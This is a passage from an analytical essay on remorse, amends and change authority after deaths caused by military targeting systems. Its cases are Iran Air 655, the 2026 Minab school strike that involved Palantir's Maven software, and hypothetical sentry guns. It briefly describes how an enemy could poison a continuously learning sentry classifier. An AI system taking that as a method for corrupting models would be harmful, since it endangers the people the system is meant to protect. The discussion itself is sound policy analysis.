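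After that, the choice is rarely so stark. An army that can afford sixty armed sentries can usually afford both, and an apology costs almost nothing. Amends also have good results, since villagers who trust the army are more likely to tell it about a missing permit. The case is harder when there are no such benefits, for example if the widow has moved abroad and nobody else will ever hear whether the army wrote to her. If the army still owes her the letter, results can't be the whole reason. A consequentialist can deny that it owes the letter, but the same reasoning would let the man with the $500 debt pay a needier stranger instead.

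### What amends can consist of

Walker writes that "no wrong is ever undone", and that what follows a wrong either does right by the victim or doesn't. She begins with Ariel Dorfman's play *Death and the Maiden*, in which Paulina Salas, a torture survivor, takes captive the doctor she believes tortured her. Paulina imagines doing to him everything he did to her, but decides she wants a full confession in his own handwriting. Walker argues that victims look for more than retaliation, and her list of responses to wrongdoing also includes establishing the truth for the record, apology, memorials and preventing similar wrongs. Prevention requires the least contact with the victim, and it is the only response an organisation makes if all it does is update its machines.

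The farmer's family might want the truth first, including the recording if they can bear to watch it. An apology should express regret and also admit that the army wronged him. Payment can replace his earnings, and the army shouldn't require the family's silence in return.

The army can also give survivors a say in the reform, which could make an update part of the amends. Suppose the widow explains that the farmers swap irrigation turns every few days, so a monthly list of permits will always be out of date. If the army changes the procedure because of what she said, and tells her so, a change that might have been routine maintenance also becomes a response to the person the army wronged. Wilburn describes a related effect at South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, where telling one's story and having it accepted into the public record itself helped to restore something.

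Even if the widow has a say in what happens to the sentries, the army may refuse to remove them altogether if she wants that. She may also want no part in the decision, and nobody should make her feel that the next farmer's safety depends on her attending meetings.

### Whether the dead become test data

Some people will find it repugnant to improve a weapon through the deaths it causes, because the army that killed the farmer adds his picture to a training set and gets a better gun.

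War already supplies training data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine is letting allies use its battlefield data to train software for drones. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the data includes millions of drone videos. Some of them presumably show people dying. Ukraine is defending itself, and killing enemy soldiers in battle isn't wrongful in the sense used here, but engineers are still using somebody's last moments as training material.

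Learning from a death that has already happened is easier to defend than the objection suggests, because nobody killed the farmer in order to learn from it. If the army refused on principle to use his picture, that would not help him, and another man carrying a hoe might die. The army could still behave badly, for example by showing the recording to contractors without asking his family, or by telling the family that he died to make the sentries safer.

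Fielding a machine while expecting to learn from the deaths it will cause is a different matter. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues formally for something close to this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, though he mostly considers lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. In his model, a regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ in each of two periods. With probability $\mu$ the technology is harmful, and then it also does damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. If the regulator can't learn anything, it should allow the technology only when $b > \mu d$, that is, when $\mu < b/d$.

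Now suppose that harm shows up only in real use, and that the regulator can withdraw the technology after the first period. If no harm appears, which has probability $1-\mu$, the regulator can carry on with confidence and collect $b$ again, discounted by a factor $\delta$ because it comes later. Full adoption is then worthwhile if

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

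Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff it starts from gives a plus. With $b = 1$, $d = 4$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 25% to about 39%.

Between 25% and 39%, the regulator allows the technology only because of what it will learn. This suggests applying the test-data objection by asking whether an organisation would field its machine even if it could learn nothing from the harm. If it would, the deaths are a foreseen harm, which may still be too great. If it wouldn't, the people who die are subjects in an experiment. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to experiment on them, and the farmer did not consent.

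Gans also uses "reversible" in a narrow sense, meaning that the regulator can withdraw the technology but can't undo the damage from the first period. Any deaths in that period are permanent even in the reversible case, but they enter the model only as part of $d$.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that introducing driverless cars once they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Cars that are safer than human drivers save lives from the start, whether or not anyone learns from their crashes, but it is hard to know in advance that they are safer.

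### Learning without a death

The argument for deploying a machine early is much weaker if there is another way to learn about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans attributes his disagreement with them to their assumption that learning doesn't depend on adoption. An organisation that wants to learn from real use should first show that it couldn't learn the same thing from simulation, near misses or a gradual release.

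None of these is a complete substitute. A simulation tests only the hazards someone thought to include, so the sentry would have scored very well in a simulated strip without farm tools. Near-miss reports depend on someone recognising the near miss. If a sentry aims at a herder who happens to leave the strip after five seconds, its log will record an armed intruder who retreated.

Gradual release reduces the number of people at risk, but it also slows learning. At the error rate assumed earlier, ten sentries would fire on an unarmed person about once every 252 weeks, compared with once every 42 weeks for sixty. If only a death can reveal the fault, someone still has to die before the army finds it, and that takes longer with fewer sentries. The extra years help only if the army uses them to look for other evidence, for example by sending someone to find out who that herder was.

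### When waiting is worth more than it seems

Economists have a precise explanation of why delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. It goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and the usual example is wild land. Developers can't restore a valley once they have flooded it, but if they leave it alone, they can still flood it next year. Waiting has extra value if people may learn in the meantime how much they value the valley. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so a pause in which nobody investigates anything has no quasi-option value.

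A shot, like the flooding of a valley, cannot be undone. In the earlier invented figures, sentries using the old threshold would fire at 105 people, 95 of them attackers and 10 harmless. Suppose each attacker who gets past a sentry kills one person on average. Suppose also that a sentry can wait ten seconds for a soldier with a searchlight to identify the person correctly, and that 4% of attackers get through during the wait.

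| What the sentries do | Harmless people they kill | People the attackers kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Never fire | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Wait, look, then decide | 0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Waiting saves about six people, because the soldier's information is worth ten lives and the delay loses 3.8. An army that compared only the first two rows would fire at once.

The result depends on how much can go wrong during the wait. If 20% of attackers got through, the delay would cause 19 deaths and the army should fire at once. A soldier's death is as irreversible as the farmer's, so irreversibility is a reason for firing as well as for waiting. Waiting is better only if the army learns enough from it, quickly enough.

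### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic, and flew towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away. His two missiles destroyed Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled service to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

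Waiting didn't help because the information reaching Rogers got worse. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes from the ship's tapes. Aegis, the ship's combat system, combined radar, computers and missiles. It did not learn, and it served as a decision-support system because people identified the aircraft and Rogers decided to fire.

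Early in the flight, an operator noticed an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment was still checking the area around the airfield after the airliner had left it, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew continued to believe the airliner was an F-14. About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor began reporting that it was descending. The tapes show it climbing the whole time, to more than 12,000 feet. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the investigators concluded that he had seen that figure 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as the aircraft fell. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the airliner was not a threat.

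Fogarty found that Aegis had functioned as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But the design was part of the problem, because the large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers couldn't show altitude as it changed. Somebody had to read it from a small display of figures at a console. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had one of these displays in front of him, but he accepted other crew members' reports without checking them. A system meant to help a captain decide within minutes is badly designed if he can't easily see whether an aircraft is climbing or diving, even if every part meets its specification.

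Time's *Blaming men not machines* took its headline from leaked findings, but the final report didn't hold the men culpable either. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the only administrative censure in the US Department of Defense papers withdrawn. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

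Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, make the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically, and study how stress affects crews. He also wanted missile exercises to include target drones that flew like airliners. Crowe, who called the incident one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle, asked for displays that would separate crucial information from the rest. These changes addressed the design as well as the crew's mistakes. The Navy could have learned that it needed them without killing anyone, since a few exercises with airliner-like drones might have shown how easily a crew could lose track of an aircraft's altitude.

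Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, which had already been revised after an Iraqi jet attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 of its crew. The revised rules made clear that American commanders didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. The revision gave crews more protection against another such attack, but it may have made the deaths Fogarty investigated more likely.

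### Regret and payment without liability

On the day the Iranian jetliner was shot down, before anyone had investigated, President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" and said he deeply regretted any loss of life (Reagan, 1988, *Statement on the Destruction of an Iranian Jetliner*). Eight days later he offered the families compensation. The White House called the payments *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary, denied any legal liability, and assigned responsibility to those who refused to end the war between Iran and Iraq, and to Iran in particular (Reagan Library, 1988).

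According to an internal paper from the Reagan Library (2024), the Latin mattered because states must pay for harm from unlawful or grossly negligent force, but not for incidental harm from lawful force. Accepting a duty to pay would therefore have implied that the Navy had acted unlawfully or with gross negligence.

There is a case for paying without admitting wrongdoing. Officials who sincerely believed that Rogers had acted reasonably couldn't honestly confess to a wrong, and a government that doesn't have to admit anything can pay sooner. Most of these families still had to wait. Papers Past's *Crash compo. offered*, a 1989 newspaper report, says the United States would not negotiate the amounts, and that relatives of the Iranian victims would have to wait until it found an intermediary to distribute the money.

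Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shooting. Under the *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million to settle this and other disputes. Of that, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 for each victim. The agreement records that the United States had expressed "deep regret", contains no admission of liability and sets no legal precedent. The court closed the case without ruling on whether the shooting was lawful.

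Iraq had agreed in 1989 to pay an average of $739,200 for each of the 37 Americans killed on the Stark, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). That is about three times the average for the Iranian victims. Differences in expected earnings might explain some of the gap, but an Iranian family could easily take the gap as a judgment on what their relative's life was worth.

Of the amends Walker discusses, the families received truth most fully. Within seven weeks the Pentagon had approved a detailed report whose evidence contradicted the crew's claim that the aircraft was descending. The families eventually received money and an expression of regret that did not admit a wrong. None of the published recommendations gave them any part in deciding what the Navy should change.

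## Repair without acknowledgement: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By 5 December, more than nine months later, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings, whereas it took about seven weeks to approve a detailed report on Iran Air flight 655. Meanwhile, the company that makes the Pentagon's targeting software had added new checks to it.

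On the first day of the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The investigation relies on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and is the fullest public account of what went wrong. Bloomberg calls the strike the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

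Iranian sources give different totals. Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack* reports at least 155 dead, including 120 children, and Mehr News Agency's *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* reports 175. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, but Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) gives a total of 168, including 123 children. Bloomberg's count fits the lower number of children, so someone probably mistook the total of 168 for the number of children.

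### People approved the target

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and helps military staff turn them into lists of proposed targets. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, was built into it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has publicly established whether it had any part in proposing the school.

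Maven was a decision-support system in this case, because people approved the strike. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally each have a part in handling a proposed target before a crew launches anything, a process the military calls the "kill chain". The Minab site was already labelled as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's military, when it was entered into Maven, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

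In March, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* described the strike as intended for a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. Bloomberg later reported that the school's own site was on the target list. If so, the missiles hit the site people had targeted, and the error was in the target information.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The label was probably correct once, since satellite pictures from 2013 show the building inside the naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the main target database.

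That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and a government watchdog had criticised the system in 2020. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, a failure much like the one that lost the farmer's permit.

The pictures used for the strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. That would date them to about 2019, after the soccer pitch appeared. Outdated imagery may therefore not fully explain the mistake, since even the old pictures could have raised doubts if somebody had checked the label against them.

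Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official as saying that analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance and may not review them again until commanders consider a strike. The last weeks before the war were therefore the time to check them. But the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

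Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. KEYT, which carried CNN's reporting, reported that senior commanders, in a rush to provide targets, decided to bypass those warnings. Two of the sources described the reason as "expediency".

If a careful re-check takes an analyst four hours, skipping it for a thousand targets would have saved 4,000 hours, or one working week for 100 analysts. That is a lot of specialists, and their jobs had been hard to fill for years, according to Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Maven came from. But the United States and Israel struck first, so they largely set their own deadline. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to identify a moving aircraft, whereas the school had been visible to satellites for about a decade.

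### A reform and its reversal

In August 2021 the American military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike. The Biden administration responded by building up civilian harm mitigation teams in the Pentagon. The teams map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be there, and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. This was the kind of change that remorse should produce, and it went well beyond a narrow fix because the teams' work wasn't limited to drones or to Kabul.

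Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. According to the Los Angeles Times, he cut a number of teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people altogether. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, went from ten such staff to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the school site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Its reviews had become routine but had never been compulsory.

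A full team might still have missed the school. Ten people spending four hours on each target would need ten weeks to review a thousand, so they would have had to choose which to examine. A compound in a town, with a wall through the middle and a soccer pitch on one side, would have been a sensible choice, but they might not have chosen it.

The reversal weakens the argument that an institution's rules can outlast the people who felt bad. The Kabul reform lasted less than five years. A defence secretary could undo it by cutting posts, without having to argue that the Kabul strike had been acceptable.

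### Humans, software or both

The strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and some people suspected Claude. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the problem was the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for choosing targets, not AI's presence in the kill chain. Shanahan likewise said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

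Good evidence supports this view. The label was wrong long before anyone fed it into Maven, and a clerk copying targets from the same database onto paper would have copied the school too. A shorter list might still have included the school, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high among Centcom's priorities.

Officials involved in the internal inquiry nevertheless told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this, but people who see a tidy target file with no warning on it can easily assume it has been checked. This resembles the complacency of Uber's operator in Tempe, although she knew that watching the road was her job.

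Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting bad intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People can rely too much on a machine, so the failure can be human even if the software's place in their work contributed to it. Palantir may also be right about its contract, but a contract protects civilians only if the people using the software know what it leaves out, and some of them evidently didn't. Palantir had staff at Centcom's headquarters to keep Maven running, though no public evidence shows whether they knew about the misunderstanding.

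CNN's story is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the platform was already warning people about old intelligence, it is unclear why Centcom staff needed Maven to do it. Perhaps commanders received the warnings and overrode them, while staff further down saw only the finished list. Or the warnings may have been so common that people stopped reading them. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the unpublished report is the most likely place to find out which is right.

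### What changed

After the strike, Palantir added new tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies.

This check seems like a useful repair, and it goes beyond the school in Minab. The company built it within about seven months, which suggests that such a check was technically possible. Like the repairs that Rule 407 covers, it doesn't prove that anyone had been at fault.

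How much the tools help also depends on what people do with a flag. If they catch a share $c$ of the outdated targets and commanders act on a share $a$ of those flags, the share of outdated targets that still gets through is

$$1 - c\,a$$

A tool that catches 90% of errors would let 10% through if commanders heeded every flag, but 55% if they overrode half of the flags to save time. According to CNN, commanders had overridden warnings before the Minab strike, and a better detector wouldn't have changed their minds.

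Other responses have also involved more software. Some targeting experts would like automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, a sensible and cheap check for a school that operated openly. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme before its investigation had ended. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and asks why no equally clear public rule requires the military to slow down after grave harm to civilians.

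Across 13,500 strikes, even a small error rate matters. If one target file in a thousand misidentifies a building, and each strike hits a different target, the strikes will hit 13 or 14 buildings by mistake.

In October, Centcom held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has told Congress that the command is working to improve in this area. But there is no public sign that Hegseth has restored the staff he cut.

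### What better targeting software did in Somalia

Supporters of military AI argue that it will spare civilians. Palantir told reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the same hope, along with the view that software can't replace professional judgment.

Shabibi (2026) provides an early test in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm. The American military began using Maven's computer vision, software that detects objects in pictures and video, at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose,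 Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 deaths came from strikes being deadlier on average.

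That last change is weak evidence. With so few strikes, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk hadn't changed.

The military also changed its rules at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike wouldn't hurt civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. The looser rules could explain the whole increase even if the software had no effect. They also applied for about the last nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

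Airwars doesn't know which strikes used Maven, because that is classified. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes involved AI. If that's true, the Pentagon can't test its claim that AI protects civilians. The death counts are minimums. The models of 2017 were also much cruder than today's. Manson's book puts their accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, though that figure isn't specific to Somalia.

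The study therefore can't show that Maven killed more people, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it does. It finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Somebody could still argue that the same 153 strikes would have killed more civilians without Maven.

The study is more useful for challenging the assumption that a more accurate tool will reduce total deaths. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets faster. If an army carries out 2.4 times as many strikes, as in Somalia, each strike must kill about 58% fewer civilians on average to keep the total the same. A repair that made each strike a fifth less deadly to civilians would improve Maven, but more civilians could still die if it also doubled the number of strikes.

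Better detection also doesn't establish who has been detected. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man called Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle, being driven home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, reviewed the case again after NPR investigated, and never released the result.

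### What the Pentagon has withheld

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily reached the same conclusion. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. According to KTNV, he later said he wasn't certain, and then that he would accept the Pentagon's result. In July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By then, weapons analysts had identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran doesn't have.

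The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. Waiting can be reasonable, since officials who speak too early often get things wrong, as Reagan did on the day of the Iran Air shooting. But the Pentagon itself caused some of the delay. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* covers a July CNN story in which three sources said that leaders had held off for months on ordering a standard intelligence review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. By early December, with the elections over, the report still hadn't appeared.

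Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to release its findings on the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, covered one such demand in July, and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October. A provision in the House defence bill would give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and giving it to a committee is not the same as telling the families.

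In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the military had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but Hindustan Times notes that the finding could support later cases in international courts.

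The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Another official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. That statement addresses deliberate killing, but the mission's complaint was that nobody had checked properly. An honest mistake about a target is a poor defence if a feasible check would have prevented it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made the same complaint as the mission in March, treating the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

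Admitting the mistake would carry legal risks. Iran says it has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and is considering going to the International Criminal Court. Lawyers would advise the Pentagon to say little. But the families' claim to an explanation doesn't depend on those cases, and the American government published its findings about flight 655 while denying liability.

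### The five parts of remorse

The Pentagon has earned at most half a point out of five for its response to the Minab school strike. Uber earned about two and a half on the same test for its response to Elaine Herzberg's death.

The institution hasn't publicly acknowledged the wrong. Officials have described the failures to reporters in detail, but their anonymous admissions aren't addressed to anyone. The institution also hasn't accepted responsibility for the strike. Its president has blamed the other side, and its spokespeople refer every question to an unfinished inquiry.

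An institution can suffer remorse only through its members, and some members of the military are trying to leave. *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, published by Truthout, which opposes the war, quotes the head of an organisation that helps service members apply for discharge as conscientious objectors. He said applicants often mention Minab as their breaking point. If the people most troubled by the strike leave, the military will have fewer members who feel anything like remorse for it.

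The Pentagon has announced no compensation or other amends. The United States did more after its aircraft destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. President Obama apologised to the organisation's president, 16 members of the military received administrative punishments, and the government arranged $6,000 for each bereaved family. Some survivors reasonably called their $3,000 payments insulting, since the families of flight 655 had received about forty times as much for each death as the Kunduz families did.

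The half point is for change, and Palantir deserves much of the credit for it. The loss of the civilian-harm teams counts against it. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. The Pentagon appears to have accepted some fixes without acknowledging its mistakes.

### Whether anyone can trust the repair

A parent in Minab might reasonably care more about preventing a strike on another school than about an apology. If the new tools work, they will protect children whether or not anyone in Washington is sorry. But outsiders have only an unnamed person's word that the tools have caught anything. They don't know how many outdated targets the tools have missed, how many false alarms there have been, or whether a commander in a hurry can still switch off a warning.

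They also can't tell whether Palantir fixed the right problem. New checks inside Maven would help if the staff saw no warnings. If commanders saw the warnings and ignored them, the checks would help much less, and the Pentagon would do better to require a named officer to justify every override in writing.

Secrecy has military value here because a full account of the target database's weaknesses would help Iran and others. The Pentagon dealt with the same problem after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, during the same war. The Army gave their families a report of nearly 400 pages with the sensitive parts blacked out, as The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes, and a general briefed at least three of the families in person. Several relatives came away frustrated because they felt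 that nobody was being held accountable, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The disclosure still gave them something specific to dispute.

The Pentagon could do something similar for Minab. It could run the school's target file, as it stood on 27 February, through the repaired version of Maven with independent observers present, and announce whether the software flags it. Iran would learn very little from the answer, since everyone already knows the building was a school.

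## Who may change a fielded weapon

A private company wrote the software checks added to Maven after the Minab strike, and the public doesn't know who approved them or who could switch them off. Change authority is the power to approve, refuse, install or reverse an update to a fielded system, one in operational use.

Suppose an engineer at the company that built the sentry guns finds in her laboratory that a hoe on a shoulder scores above 0.90. What happens next depends on who has the power to:

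1. propose an update, by sending the army a retrained classifier and its test results;
2. approve it for use;
3. install it, which takes access to the guns or their network;
4. refuse it and keep the old version running;
5. reverse it, by putting the old version back if the new one does badly.

An officer who rejects the new classifier and leaves the guns armed has chosen to keep weapons with a known fault in service near the farmer's neighbours. That choice is easy to overlook because it leaves everything as it was.

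### Five possible holders

The maker knows the weapon best. Its engineers have the training images, and if it sells the same sentry gun to four armies, it can learn about a fault from one army's accident before the other three have had one. It also has a reason to keep quiet about a fault, because it may lose a contract by admitting it. And an army can't safely depend on a gun that a company could alter or turn off during a battle over a principle, an unpaid bill or an order from the company's own government.

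The armed service has the best claim to approve updates because it owns the weapon, has the records from all sixty sentries and must answer for the people they kill. However, it would be judging its own conduct. A stricter classifier reduces the risk to farmers but increases the risk to soldiers, and the officers making that choice live and work with the soldiers. They may also delay a repair if approving it means admitting that the guns were faulty.

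A commander in the field is well placed to disarm a sentry or correct its map, but not to retrain its classifier. He often has the relevant facts first, such as that the irrigation season has begun and men now cross the strip before dawn, and he can act on them that night. But he sees only a handful of incidents, and a recent death may affect his choice of a new threshold. If every commander adjusted his own guns, the army would soon have dozens of versions to track, and a test on one would prove little about the others.

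An outside reviewer, such as an independent safety board, has no delivery date to meet and no mistake of its own to hide. It could also hear from the farmers, who otherwise have no part in the process. But it would need access to military secrets, and its staff wouldn't be in danger at the depot if a stricter sentry let an attacker through. It might also be slow, and if it had a veto, a fault could stay in place for a year while it studied the repair. It is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a disarmed weapon may go back into service.

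The last candidate is the system itself, if it keeps learning while in use. The sentries might adapt to an enemy's new tactics within two days, but nobody would have approved the new version, and after a death investigators might have sixty different classifiers to examine. The sentries would also be learning from poor evidence, because they rarely get information about the identity of people they didn't fire on. An enemy could exploit the learning by sending unarmed men with poles across the strip every evening for a month, until the classifier stopped treating long objects as dangerous, and then sending men with rifles. It would be safer to let a copy learn on a computer that isn't connected to a gun and to treat the result as a proposal like any other.

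The powers to change a fielded weapon could be split among several holders. Anyone, including the farmers, could propose an update. The service could approve and install it, and an outside reviewer could see every refusal. The commander could disarm a gun or restore an earlier approved version without asking first.

### Directive 3000.09

American rules give most of these powers to the Pentagon. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, to the point that the earlier approval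 no longer covers it.

It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. If the sentries were American, raising their threshold from 0.90 to 0.97 probably wouldn't count. Retraining the classifier might, because the weights largely determine whom the gun shoots. But a service could argue that the retrained program still has the same purpose, which is to recognise rifles. The service makes that judgement first because it submits weapons for review. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a review is necessary, but only if someone asks it.

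One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend an installation against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. Patriot, which fires at missiles and aircraft, seems to qualify, but the sentries don't because they fire at people.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of four senior officials requests it. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The waiver does not cover the separate chapter on testing, so engineers would still have to test the weapon.

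That chapter also covers changes too small for a new senior review. After a weapon's first round of operational tests, any further change needs enough testing to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Before fielding, the three officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Pentagon sets no deadline, however, for officials to approve the correction.

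The testing needs people to do it, but the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Somebody also has to notice when a fielded weapon is misbehaving. Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be arranged.

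### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

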